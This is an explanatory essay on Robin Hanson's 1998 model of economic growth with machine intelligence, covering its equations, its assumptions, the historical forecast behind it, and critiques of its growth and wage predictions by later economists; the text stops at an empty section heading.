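# Robin Hanson's "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence": the model, its critics and its use in forecasting

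## What did Hanson ask, and what did he assume?

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 1998 working paper, the American economist Robin Hanson used a standard economic growth model to work out what would happen to output, wages and population if machines could replace human workers. He called such machines machine intelligences. The term covers both AI programs and uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, accurate enough to do any thinking the original person could do. With parameters that Hanson called conservative, world output goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. This figure applies only once cheap machine workers exist, and the model does not predict when that will be.

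Hanson's question goes back to 1821, when David Ricardo recognised that machines able to replace workers directly could have dramatic effects on wages and population. For most of the time since then, new machinery has tended to raise the demand for skilled labor, and computers seem to have strengthened the trend. Machines have mostly complemented human work, making it more valuable, and only sometimes substituted for it. A few well-known economists, including John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief, nevertheless forecast that machines would eventually replace most labor. Hanson repeats the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's comparison with transport technology, which first complemented horses, with carriages, and later replaced them, with cars. He wanted a model in which machines could first complement human workers and later replace them, and he found very little research on what would follow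 if that happened.

### The paper's history

Hanson trained in physics and worked on machine learning at Lockheed and NASA before taking a doctorate in social science at Caltech. In 1998 he held a health policy fellowship at Berkeley. He explained his interest in such questions on his web page *The Economics of Science Fiction*. He thought science fiction writers and engineers worked out future technologies carefully but with "laughable economic assumptions", while professional economists almost completely ignored specific future technologies. He had already written about uploads in a 1994 essay, but without a formal model.

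On 30 September 1998 Hanson announced the paper on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, with a three-sentence abstract. A later version replaced "Assuming" with "Given" in the title and had a longer abstract. Hanson dated that version October 1998 on his science fiction page but "Aug.? '98" (his question mark) in *Robin Hanson's Working Papers with Abstracts*.

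Later writers usually cite the paper as Hanson (2001), but no journal seems to have published it. Hanson was at one stage revising it for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. His vita, which counts citations to April 2022, still lists the paper under 1998, with 69 citations and no journal, and classes it as "other", meaning neither peer reviewed nor edited. It is hard to establish what he changed for 2001. The archived copy still carries a Berkeley address, and he left Berkeley in 1999, so much of the text may well be older than 2001.

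### Growth models from scratch

A growth model begins with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of labor, capital and technology in use. Capital means things people have made that help them produce goods and services, such as factories and roads. Hanson also includes education and training. The model also has rules for how the inputs change. For capital, the rule is that people consume part of each year's output and turn the rest into new capital, which adds to output the next year.

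The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Under competition, it also sets the input's price. If one firm paid a worker less than the worker's marginal product, another would offer more, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a guide for readers without a background in economics.

A tenth tractor adds less to a farm than the first did. For the same reason, growth from capital alone slows towards zero in the kind of production function Hanson used. For an economy to keep growing quickly, something else has to improve, which economists call technology. In an exogenous model, technology improves at a rate fixed from outside, while in an endogenous model the rate depends on what the economy does, such as how much it has already produced. Hanson took the standard exogenous model, named after Robert Solow and Trevor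 Swan, and changed as little of it as he could.

### The production function

His formula is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labor, M ordinary computers, and K every other kind of capital. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The powers α, β and γ determine how much each input matters. In his numerical example Hanson set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, so that doubling labor alone raises output by about 19 percent, and doubling the stock of ordinary computers raises it by a little over 1 percent.

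Hanson gives computers their own variable, M, only because their price had long been falling much faster than other prices. He sorts borderline items by the same test, so software belongs in M if it has been getting cheaper the way hardware has, and in K if it has not.

The change he made to the standard model is one line long:

L = H + U

H is human labor and U is the labor of machine intelligences, measured so that one unit of U does the work of one unit of H. Total labor L is H + U, which makes the two perfect substitutes. The wage in this model is αY/L. Ordinary computers raise Y without changing L, so they raise wages. Machine intelligences raise both, but because α is below one, L grows proportionally faster than Y and the wage falls. The same hardware can therefore raise or lower wages, depending on whether its owner uses it as ordinary computers (M) or machine intelligences (U).

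In textbook versions the powers add up to one, so doubling every input doubles output. Trammell and Korinek remark that doubling the earth, with all its labor and capital, would presumably double output. Hanson's powers add up to 0.77, so doubling labor, computers and other capital together raises output by only about 71 percent.

He did this to keep growth steady. Once machines can serve as labor, every input in the formula can be made from output. If the powers then added up to one, an economy with twice the output could build twice the inputs and get twice the output again. Any steady improvement in technology would then push the growth rate up without limit, leaving no constant percentage rate to solve for. The world economy had grown at a roughly steady rate for half a century, and economists look for models that can reproduce steady growth.

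The shortfall could also represent an input missing from the model, though Hanson does not name one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek (2023) follow him in using the Cobb-Douglas form for a world with a fixed factor, an input such as land that nobody can make more of. If land has a power of its own and its quantity never changes, doubling everything else gives less than double the output. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in today's economy below 5 percent. Hanson's powers leave 23 percent unaccounted for, a much heavier drag on growth than land alone would justify, and he listed the strong diminishing returns among the reasons his estimate was probably too low. If every input earns just its marginal product, the payments come to 77 percent of output, and the model does not specify who gets the rest. Hanson says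 only that the powers are lower bounds on the inputs' shares.

### The other assumptions

A second equation divides output between consumption and new capital. A new unit of computer capital costs P units of ordinary output, whether it is used as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker. Most of the remaining assumptions are about how these quantities change.

| Assumption | What it does in the model |
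|---|---|
| The computer price P falls at a constant rate | Makes machine workers affordable sooner or later |
| General technology A improves at a constant rate from outside | Provides growth before the switch, and stops faster growth from speeding up technology |
| The human population grows at a fixed rate, and people work a fixed share of their hours | Keeps human labor scarce while output grows, so wages rise |
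| Investors demand a constant interest rate whenever growth is steady | Fixes what every kind of capital has to earn |
| Capital does not wear out | Leaves the falling price as the only way a computer loses value |
| People can build any capital at once, machine workers included, and in any number | Lets the machine population keep up with any demand for labor |
| Different kinds of capital take the same mix of inputs to make | Allows one formula to cover all production |

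The assumption of a constant interest rate is less restrictive than it sounds, because the rate has to be constant only along a path of steady growth and can be higher on a faster path. The assumption of instant building matters far more. A human population takes decades to double, but in Hanson's model the number of machine workers can double as soon as doing so is profitable. Real factories take years to build and chips need specialised plants, so the assumption overstates the speed of any transition and is not "conservative" in this respect.

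### When machine workers start to pay

An investor who buys a computer gives up the interest the money would have earned elsewhere. The computer also loses value every year, because new ones get cheaper. It has to earn enough to cover both. If I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall, investors buy ordinary computers up to the point where

marginal product of a computer = (I + d) · P

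Ordinary capital, whose price does not fall, has to earn only I per unit of cost. Rapidly falling prices therefore make computers a worse investment than one would expect from their usefulness, and a buyer would often do better to wait.

Invented round numbers show how the switch comes about. Suppose the hardware for one machine worker costs $1 million, a human in the same job earns $50,000 a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's example, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. The machine then has to earn around $397,000 a year, mostly to cover its loss in value. A human costs much less, so nobody builds the machine, U is zero, and all labor is human. Investors still buy ordinary computers, because the first few are worth a great deal in the jobs they do best. During this stage the wage is αY/H, a fixed fraction of output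 per person, so it rises with output per person.

Six years later the same hardware costs $125,000 and has to bring in about $49,600, so the machine worker now pays for itself. It reaches that point slightly earlier if human wages have been rising in the meantime.

In Hanson's test, investors choose between using hardware for ordinary computing and using it for machine workers. While the marginal product of labor is below that of ordinary computers, all new hardware goes to ordinary computing. When labor's marginal product reaches that of ordinary computers, investors start to build machine workers as well. From then on the two marginal products stay equal, because if machine workers earned more, investors would build more of them, and the larger supply of labor would lower its marginal product until the gap closed. The wage then equals (I + d) · P, and it falls as computers get cheaper.

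In this sequence, a machine worker is available from the start, but at an absurdly high price. The price falls smoothly, and the switch comes when buying one starts to make sense, so no one has to invent machine intelligence on a particular day. Rising wages also bring the switch closer. Trammell and Korinek credit Hanson, along with a later paper by Sasaki, with applying an old point about wages and automation to machines that can do every job. They go further than he did, concluding that even if the cost of a robot never falls, a growing economy with rising wages will reach the point where robots are profitable, provided that someone can build them at some finite cost.

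That proviso matters because the simplest version of the model has one price for both ordinary computers and machine workers. It therefore assumes that the know-how needed to turn a computer into a worker either already exists or gets cheaper along with the hardware. If nobody knew how to write the software, a machine worker would have no price, and decades of cheaper chips would not by themselves produce one. Hanson separates hardware from software in the last version of his model, where he explicitly assumes a rapid price fall only for hardware. The switch is sudden only in the simplest version, where computers become equally good at every human job at the same moment. If some jobs suit computers better than others, machines take them over one after another, and each computer still complements the people in all the jobs that remain.

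### The mailing-list exchange of October 1998

Hanson answered readers on the Extropians list in the first week of October. Joe Jenkins asked why he had assumed that the machines were slaves. Jenkins also doubted that their numbers could grow as fast as demand, since minds might not cope well with thousands of copies of themselves. Hanson replied that he had made no assumption about slavery and that his results did not depend on it. The paper supports this, because whoever pays for a machine worker has to recover the cost from its wages, either by owning the machine or by having a free machine repay its debt. On politics, Hanson thought the first step was to see what would happen without intervention.

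Eliezer Yudkowsky, later Hanson's main opponent on how suddenly AI might take off, thought the scenario improbable and called it a "Weak Singularity". He wrote that if it did happen, growth that fast would wreck national economies and probably lead to enormously destructive wars. Hanson asked how this was an objection. He had predicted changes in growth rates, wages and population, and a forecast of war did not contradict any of them.

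The most useful questions came from Doug Bailey (1998), who asked on 4 October, in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, whether an endogenous model would suit advanced AI better, and what would happen if machines made the use of capital drastically more efficient. Hanson answered that endogenous models make it easier to get almost any growth rate, and that he had avoided them so that nobody could accuse him of having "cooked" the speed-up. Two days later he told another reader, J. Maxwell Legg, that he meant the model as "more of a lower bound on growth rates" and had not been looking for the closest match to reality.

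Bailey pressed the point about capital, arguing that smarter machines would surely make the same capital produce more. He wrote that machine managers could replace people with business degrees and weigh scenarios faster and more thoroughly, that finance programs could reassess every division and product of a company as new data came in, and that factories could adjust to match. Hanson replied within two hours that all this "sounds well modeled by a reduction in the price of computation", and that his simple model therefore already included it.

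The reply holds if management is just another kind of labor, because a machine manager is then a unit of U, and cheaper computing means more and better management. It does not cover machine managers that keep finding better ways to organise production. That would raise the growth rate of A, which machines cannot affect in the exogenous model. Hanson had allowed for this in his first answer to Bailey by making an exception for changes in the rate at which the use of capital improves. He had also said there that a simple endogenous model would be interesting to try. The archived copy of the paper contains such a model, in which technology improves with accumulated production, and Hanson thanks Bailey in the paper's first footnote. He probably added the model after the exchange.

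## How does growth jump from 4 to 45 percent a year, and is that a forecast?

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, output grows at the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its power. Hanson could therefore solve for growth once he knew how fast each input grows on a steady path. Ordinary capital grows exactly as fast as output, because investors keep adding to it until its return falls to the interest rate. Computers grow faster, at the growth rate of output plus the rate at which their price falls. Human labor grows with the population. Together these give

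g = (a + α·n + γ·d) / (1 − β − γ)

where g is the growth rate of output, a that of general technology and n that of the human population, and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. The denominator captures a feedback: more output pays for more capital and more computers, which in turn produce more output. The smaller the denominator, the stronger the feedback.

Once machine workers pay for themselves, investors add to labor in the same way as they add to computers. Population growth stops mattering, and labor's power α joins γ:

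g = (a + (α + γ)·d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

In Hanson's example, technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. Before the switch, the numerator of the growth formula is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.3466, or 0.0207. Dividing by 0.48 gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, so output doubles in 16 years. Ordinary computers already supply about 40 percent of technological progress at this stage. After the switch, the numerator is 0.01 + 0.27 × 0.3466, or 0.1036, and the denominator is 0.23. This gives growth of 45 percent a year, so output doubles in about 18 months.

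The numerator has grown fivefold and the denominator has halved, so growth is ten times faster. The 45 percent is an instantaneous rate, which with continuous compounding leaves output 57 percent higher at the end of the year than at the start. The equation compares two steady growth paths and does not describe the transition between them.

### Falling computer prices

Replacing people with machines does little for growth in this model unless the machines keep getting cheaper. Of the figures below, Hanson published only those for a two-year halving time. The others come from putting different price trends into his equation and leaving everything else unchanged.

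| Computer prices halve every | Growth before the switch | Growth after | Output then doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 6.9 years (a 10% yearly fall) | 3.3% | 16% | 4.3 years |
| 2.95 years | 3.8% | 32% | 26 months |
| 2 years (Hanson) | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 1.7 years | 4.5% | 51% | 16 months |

If computer prices stayed constant, Hanson's economy would grow about as fast after the switch to machine workers as before it. After the switch, each extra percentage point in the rate at which computer prices fall adds almost 1.2 points to growth, compared with 0.04 before. Most of the 45 percent growth therefore comes from Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise Hanson's result similarly in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They call growth above 30 percent a year "explosive", and Hanson's equation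 reaches that level if computer prices halve in 3.7 years or less.

The price trend Hanson assumed in 1998 has held up well. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, weighted by spending. The computing power a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 49 percent a year, which is the 1.7-year row in the table. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent, for which Hanson's equation gives economic growth of 40 to 64 percent a year. Progress was slower in older data. In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the top graphics chips of their day and every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically used.

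These series are only stand-ins for P. Epoch AI took peak performance from specification sheets and counted only the price of the chip or module, not the rest of the server. A machine worker also needs a building, cooling and electricity, and those do not halve in price every two years. The recent trend is also uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

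The price of getting an AI model to a given test score falls much faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that it drops by a factor of five to ten a year. If that rate were used as d in Hanson's equation, the world economy would double every three or four months. But P is the cost of a unit of computer capital, while a benchmark price is what a customer pays for a particular result. The benchmark price falls when chips get cheaper, but also when developers find more efficient algorithms or competing sellers cut their margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the gain from algorithms by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They estimated the gain at about threefold a year, a figure quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

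Some of that gain belongs in the model. If better software lets the same chip do twice as much of a worker's job, the machine worker has become cheaper in the sense Hanson meant. But the equation uses the price of a fixed amount of labor across most of the economy, falling steadily for years. A benchmark measures the price of answering a fixed set of questions, which small models can learn to answer cheaply once a large one has done it. The hardware trend probably understates d and the benchmark trend probably overstates it by a lot, and nobody has a good series for the price of machine labor itself.

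### Product shares and saving

Hanson himself tested larger product shares. He raised all three by a fifth, to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.024, and lowered the growth of general technology so that the economy before the switch grew as before. After the switch, the denominator is only 0.076, and output doubles in less than six months instead of 18. Raising the shares by 30 percent would bring their sum just above one, and growth would accelerate without limit instead of settling at a steady rate. The result is therefore very sensitive to modest changes in parameters that nobody can measure precisely.

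Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model shows how much Hanson's result depends on strong diminishing returns. Their model raises labor to the power 0.7 and capital to the power 0.3. Because these powers add up to one, the economy can keep turning output into AI workers and capital without running into diminishing returns. It can grow by more than 30 percent a year without technological progress or falling hardware prices, whereas Hanson's model with constant technology and computer prices would not grow at all once machines supply the labor. Such fast growth requires cheap AI workers and high saving. If the hardware for one worker costs $15,000, the economy has to save about 20 percent of its output.

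Hanson's equation has no saving rate, and investors supply whatever capital the growth path needs. With Hanson's example preferences, the interest rate equals the growth rate plus a few percentage points for impatience. This implies that the economy after the switch would have to reinvest 70 percent or more of its output. That is conceivable if consumption is also growing by 45 percent a year and most income goes to owners of capital, but it is a large requirement to leave unstated in an estimate described as conservative.

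### If technology improves with experience

Hanson's endogenous version works through learning by doing. General technology A rises with total past output, raised to a power φ. The computer price P falls with the total stock of past computing, raised to a power ψ. To match the growth of his main example, he needed φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89. Each doubling of accumulated output then improves technology by about 17 percent, and each doubling of accumulated computing cuts the price of a computer by about 46 percent. The growth equation becomes

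g = α·n / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

One step in the printed derivation is wrong. Hanson writes that computer prices fall at ψ times the growth rate of output. But the learning comes from computers, whose number grows faster than output by the rate at which their price falls. The correct rate is therefore ψ/(1 − ψ) times output growth, as the final equation requires. In his example, prices fall eight times as fast as output grows. The printed step could produce that only if ψ were about 8, and he requires ψ to be below one, so the error is only in the text.

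If machines take over just enough work to lower the human share from 0.25 to 0.241, with the difference going to computers, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. (This figure uses the unrounded values of φ and ψ, about 0.232 and 0.889. The rounded values give closer to 15 months.) The same change in the main model shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. At a human share of 0.24, the denominator turns negative, so steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate keeps rising.

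Hanson attributed all progress in computers and in general technology to accumulated production, which left the denominator at 0.087 before any machine worker existed. With the denominator that close to zero, a small change can set off an explosion. In his example, raising the computer share from 2 to 3 percent of output is enough, and an ordinary investment boom might do that. This version of the model also implies that there would be no steady growth without population growth. It shows the direction in which feedback from output to technology pushes growth, but its numbers are too fragile to use, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that automating 4 percent of human work sets off an explosion.

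### Where the year 2025 came from

None of these equations contains a year. Hanson expected readers to find 45 percent too far from experience to take seriously, so he cited his earlier study of the history of world growth. According to the paper, that study gave a "median prediction" that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. He said the uncertainties were large and claimed only that the model's result should not be rejected out of hand. He also noted the coincidence that 2025 was a favorite date among people who thought hardware was the limiting factor, because cheap computers would have about as much raw power as a human brain by then.

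The study was Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of which the economic historian Brad De Long built from population figures. Hanson fitted them with a few growth eras, each with a constant doubling time. In one version, the economy doubled every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming, every 58 years in an intermediate stage after 1730, and every 15 years under modern industry.

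Hanson projected forward by assuming that the next change would resemble the earlier ones. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings of output as one of the three eras before it, it ends in 1963, 2032 or 2066. If growth then speeds up by as much as it did in one of the earlier transitions, the new doubling time is about four years, one year, five weeks or three weeks. Three dates are a very small sample, and one of them had long passed when he published the revision.

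Hanson preferred a version in which one era can blend slowly into the next. It put the next transition in 1976 or 1996 by one way of counting doublings and in 2067 or 2075 by another, with the economy then doubling about every two weeks. He also checked what each version would have predicted from data up to 1900. The first version implied that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, compared with the actual 37-fold. His preferred version implied only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of the industrial era around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method was worse at predicting dates than growth rates.

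Hanson's forecast changed a good deal. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a transition "within the next 50 years or so" to a doubling time between one month and four years. In March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he expected it within a century, with doubling in weeks. Years later, in *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, he wrote of "a century or so" and of doubling every month or faster. The 18-month doubling time fits the one-to-two-year doubling he cited in 1998, but it is more than thirty times as long as the two-week doubling time of his preferred version in 2000.

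The earlier agreement was not independent either. Three days before he announced the growth paper, Hanson wrote in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (1998) that he gave the historical trend "substantial credence", but that a theoretical model would add a lot more confidence. His best explanation so far was that uploads or AIs would remove the limit that population places on labor, so growth would follow improvements in computer hardware. He thought it might be worth trying to formalize this, and the model is that formalization. He built it knowing what rate he hoped to explain. The paper then cites the history to make the rate plausible, and the 2000 revision of the history cites the paper for the same purpose.

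Other writers have doubted the historical argument itself. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objected that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never set out systematically how to measure the quality of a fit. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, saw no very strong reason why growth eras should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, though he found Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. Hanson was more confident in October 1999, when he called such curve fitting "much more informative" than speculation about nanotechnology and AI, at least for the near term.

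The 45 percent rate comes from the model and the time frame comes from the history, so either could be wrong even if the other is right. Readers have treated them as a single prediction. One commenter on Overcoming Bias quoted the 45 percent figure, added the time frame "the next decade or two", and suggested that this might be the greatest prediction in the history of economics if it came true.

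### Growth so far

World output grew by 3.5 percent in 2025. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Hou Xintong's report for Yicai (2026). At such rates output doubles in 20 to 23 years, compared with 16 years before the switch in Hanson's example. This slower growth hardly affects his result. If the growth of general technology is lowered until the equation gives 3.3 percent today, and the recent chip trend is used, growth after the switch is still 49 percent a year.

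So far AI has added to growth mostly through the money spent on building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) ran the data-center boom through the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. He found that between mid-2024, when the boom began, and the third quarter of 2026, it raised US GDP by a total of about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market gains that came with it. An economy growing at Hanson's 45 percent a year would grow by 0.3 percent in about two and a half days.

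Furman's estimate is low partly because firms import most of the equipment, and imports don't count towards US GDP. They do count towards world output, which is what Hanson modeled. Furman also left out productivity gains, which he thinks are beginning to appear but calls "debatable and not large". His figure cannot test Hanson's speed-up, which would come from the work machines do once the data centers are running. But the economy is nowhere near Hanson's path after the switch, which would need investment of 70 percent or more of GDP. In Furman's figures, the AI buildout and all other private investment together come to less than a fifth of US GDP.

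The transition did not come in 2025, the median date. One missed median is weak evidence against a forecasting method, since half the probability lay later, and the fifty years that Hanson allowed in June 1998 run until 2048. The miss still weakens the history of past growth as a reason to believe the 45 percent figure, which is all the paper used that history for. It does not count against the rate itself, because the model predicts that rate only once machine workers become cheap. The model implies ordinary growth until then, but years of ordinary growth do not confirm it.

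The miss is more damaging to the idea that cheap hardware would be enough. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 is the cost of hardware that matches a best guess of the human brain's computing power. By Hanson's rule, with a 5 percent interest rate and prices halving every two years, such a machine has to earn only about $6,000 a year to be worth buying. If the simplest version of his model were right, with one price for ordinary computers and machine workers, investors would already be replacing people in every job that pays more than that. Either the brain does far more computing than estimated, or the main obstacle has been not knowing how to turn a computer into a worker.

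## Would the remaining human jobs slow growth, and what happens to wages?

Hanson expected automation to advance job by job, so he built a second model in which jobs differ. He gave each job a rank from 0 to 1, ordered by how far people outperform computers at it. This human advantage is a. In a job where a is 10, one person does as much as ten computers.

An employer compares costs. If a person costs seven times as much to employ as a computer, computers get every job with a human advantage below seven, and people keep the rest. The border between the two groups is b, which is also the fraction of jobs that computers do. Hanson's formula spreads the M computers evenly over the machine jobs and the H people evenly over the human jobs. At the border both ways of doing the job must produce the same amount, which gives

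M/H = a(b) × b/(1 − b)

M now covers all computers, because this model does not separate ordinary computers from machine workers.

In Hanson's example, computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters. He supposed that the human advantage, a(b), is three times as large at the later border as at the earlier one. The fraction b/(1 − b) rises ninefold, from 1/3 to 3, so the economy needs 9 × 3 = 27 times as many computers per person. It gets them in about four years. Computer prices fall to a quarter of their starting level in that time. Output per person, which he assumed to grow by 22 percent a year, rises 2.2-fold, and computers' share of the spending triples along with their share of the jobs. Multiplying 4 × 2.2 × 3 gives just under 27.

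Growth of 22 percent is far above anything in the historical record, but the result does not depend much on it. If output per person grew by only 2 percent a year, the change would take six years. (Hanson's main parameters give growth of about 25 percent at the halfway point if the human advantage rises evenly. His printed growth equation gives only about 6 percent, because it contains an extra term that does not follow from the production function.) The result depends more on the threefold difference in human advantage, for which Hanson gave no evidence. If the advantage differed by a factor of 100, the change would take over ten years at his growth rate and almost sixteen at 2 percent.

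A third model splits the inputs further, so that people do a job with labor and training while computers do it with hardware and software. A single border still separates human jobs from machine jobs, and Hanson's results for growth, wages and the number of machines also hold in this model.

### Essential jobs as bottlenecks

Whether the last human jobs slow growth depends on how jobs combine in production. Hanson again used the Cobb-Douglas form, in which a fixed share of what the economy pays for labor and computing goes to each job. If people keep a tenth of the jobs, a tenth of those payments goes to human jobs, however cheap the other jobs become.

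The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is exactly one in the Cobb-Douglas form, but Aghion, Jones and Jones set it below one in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Suppose people do a tenth of all tasks and the output of those tasks stays fixed, while machines do a million times as much of everything else. Total output rises about 250,000-fold in the Cobb-Douglas form. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only tenfold, and better machines would add almost nothing more.

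In such an economy, tasks that are essential but hard to improve absorb a growing share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Farming became vastly more productive and shrank to a small share of the economy, while the share of many services without such gains grew. Aghion and his coauthors point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

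They also had a historical reason for moving away from Cobb-Douglas. In 1998, the year of Hanson's paper, Joseph Zeira published a model of automation with the same Cobb-Douglas structure. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as automation advanced, but both were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and his coauthors could reproduce that stability with an elasticity below one. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth stays steady, and labor still earns about two thirds of income even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent.

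Hanson considered a weaker version of the problem, in which some jobs stay human permanently because customers pay for the status of being served by a real person. If those jobs keep a 5 percent share of output, the economy after the switch doubles in 27 months instead of 18, a growth rate of 31 percent a year instead of 45. But Hanson assumed that the share would stay at 5 percent. The objection is that, with an elasticity of substitution below one, the human share would rise as machine output gets cheaper, and growth would fall back towards the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

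Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed attempt to quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They fitted a task model to US industry data, using ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last of the tasks they call weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise concludes that growth will not speed up until machines do the vast majority of these tasks.

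Critics have mostly disputed the timing. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of 30 percent or more by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Calibrating a model to past automation cannot settle this, because the dispute is over whether AI will automate tasks in the same way as earlier machines did.

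The objection is much weaker if machines can do every task at some finite cost. Aghion and colleagues also get accelerating growth in that case, because an economy that needs more of any task can build more machines to do it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why human jobs could survive without slowing growth. If a job holds back growth, the price of that work keeps rising until even a very expensive machine is worth using. The jobs left to people are therefore ones the economy can grow without, and he suggests these might include hospitality, crafts and much of academic economics.

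Restrepo's argument does not cover tasks that machines cannot do at any price or that the law reserves for people. Some physical processes may also improve slowly whoever runs them, since even a power plant run entirely by machines is limited by thermodynamics. The bottleneck objection is therefore a strong reason to expect disappointing growth from partial automation, but a much weaker reason to doubt Hanson's growth rate in the situation he described, where machines can do all the work.

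### Why wages fall in Hanson's model

After the switch, the wage equals the cost of hiring a machine worker, (I + d) · P, so at a constant interest rate it halves every two years along with computer prices. A job that paid $50,000 would pay $25,000 two years later and about $1,600 after ten years. The fall might start late, because interest rates must rise much higher as growth speeds up. If investors' impatience keeps the interest rate 3 percentage points above the growth rate, this rise roughly doubles the annual cost of a machine worker, which would hold wages up for about two years.

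The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, while output takes 18 months to double. Output per worker, counting machines as workers, therefore shrinks, and so does consumption per intelligence. Hanson called this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until it uses up any gain in living standards. He added that wages might fall below what a human needs to survive if machines can get by on less.

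The computing capacity of all Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for the past six years, according to estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite, so a machine population that doubles that often is less strange than it sounds. They calculate that the stock of chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain.

In the model with many kinds of jobs, wages can rise for a long time before they fall. A person at the border earns a(b) times as much as a computer, so wages rise whenever the human advantage at the border grows faster than the cost of a computer falls. In Hanson's four-year example, the advantage triples while the cost of a computer falls to a quarter, so wages end up about 25 percent lower, although output per person more than doubles. After that, wages depend on the human advantage in the jobs at the top of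 the ranking. If the advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If it has no limit and rises steeply enough towards the top, wages could keep rising indefinitely.

### Which assumption the fall depends on

Trammell and Korinek rebuilt a simple version of Hanson's economy, with equipment, labor and a fixed amount of land, to see what drives wages. When technology improves both robots and equipment, as in Hanson's model, wages fall towards zero. When it improves only equipment, growth still speeds up after the switch, though by less, and wages stagnate. They don't fall because a robot then always costs the same amount of output, so workers don't have to accept lower pay to compete with it. So even if machines can do every job, wages collapse only if the machines also keep getting cheaper.

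The effect on wages also depends on whether land or another factor is in fixed supply. Without a fixed factor, more robots do not by themselves lower wages, even if they are perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek compare them to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the native population. Once the economy has built the extra equipment, everyone is as productive as before. If land is fixed, however, each additional worker leaves less of it per worker, which pushes wages down. Hanson's strong diminishing returns have the same effect as a large fixed factor, so the assumption that makes his growth estimate conservative also lowers his wage forecast.

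Wages can also fall in a model without land. If robots become productive enough, investors move capital out of the tools and buildings that human workers use and into robots. Trammell and Korinek call such progress labor-depleting. In their example, wages rise only if the technology that helps human workers improves fast enough to make up for the equipment those workers lose.

The fall in wages in Hanson's model depends even more on the assumption that machines are perfect substitutes for people. If the two differ even slightly, adding many machines makes the human contribution relatively scarce and more valuable. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for wages to rise when progress improves only capital. With a land share of 5 percent, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines must be below 20, which is already close to perfect substitution. If the fixed factor's share were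 23 percent, the amount missing from Hanson's formula, the limit would be a little over four. For wages to fall as they do in Hanson's model, machines must therefore be almost exact replacements for people, or a fixed factor must be much more important than land is today.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) similarly finds, in a model with an ageing population, that AI lowers wages if it is a perfect substitute for labor and raises them if it is a complement. Output per worker rises in both cases. A falling labor share therefore does not imply falling wages, and historically the two have often moved in opposite directions. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in labor's share. They estimate that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries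 they studied. Because people still do most of the work in these economies, the data support the rising part of Hanson's wage path but cannot test the falling part.

### Later models of wages under full automation

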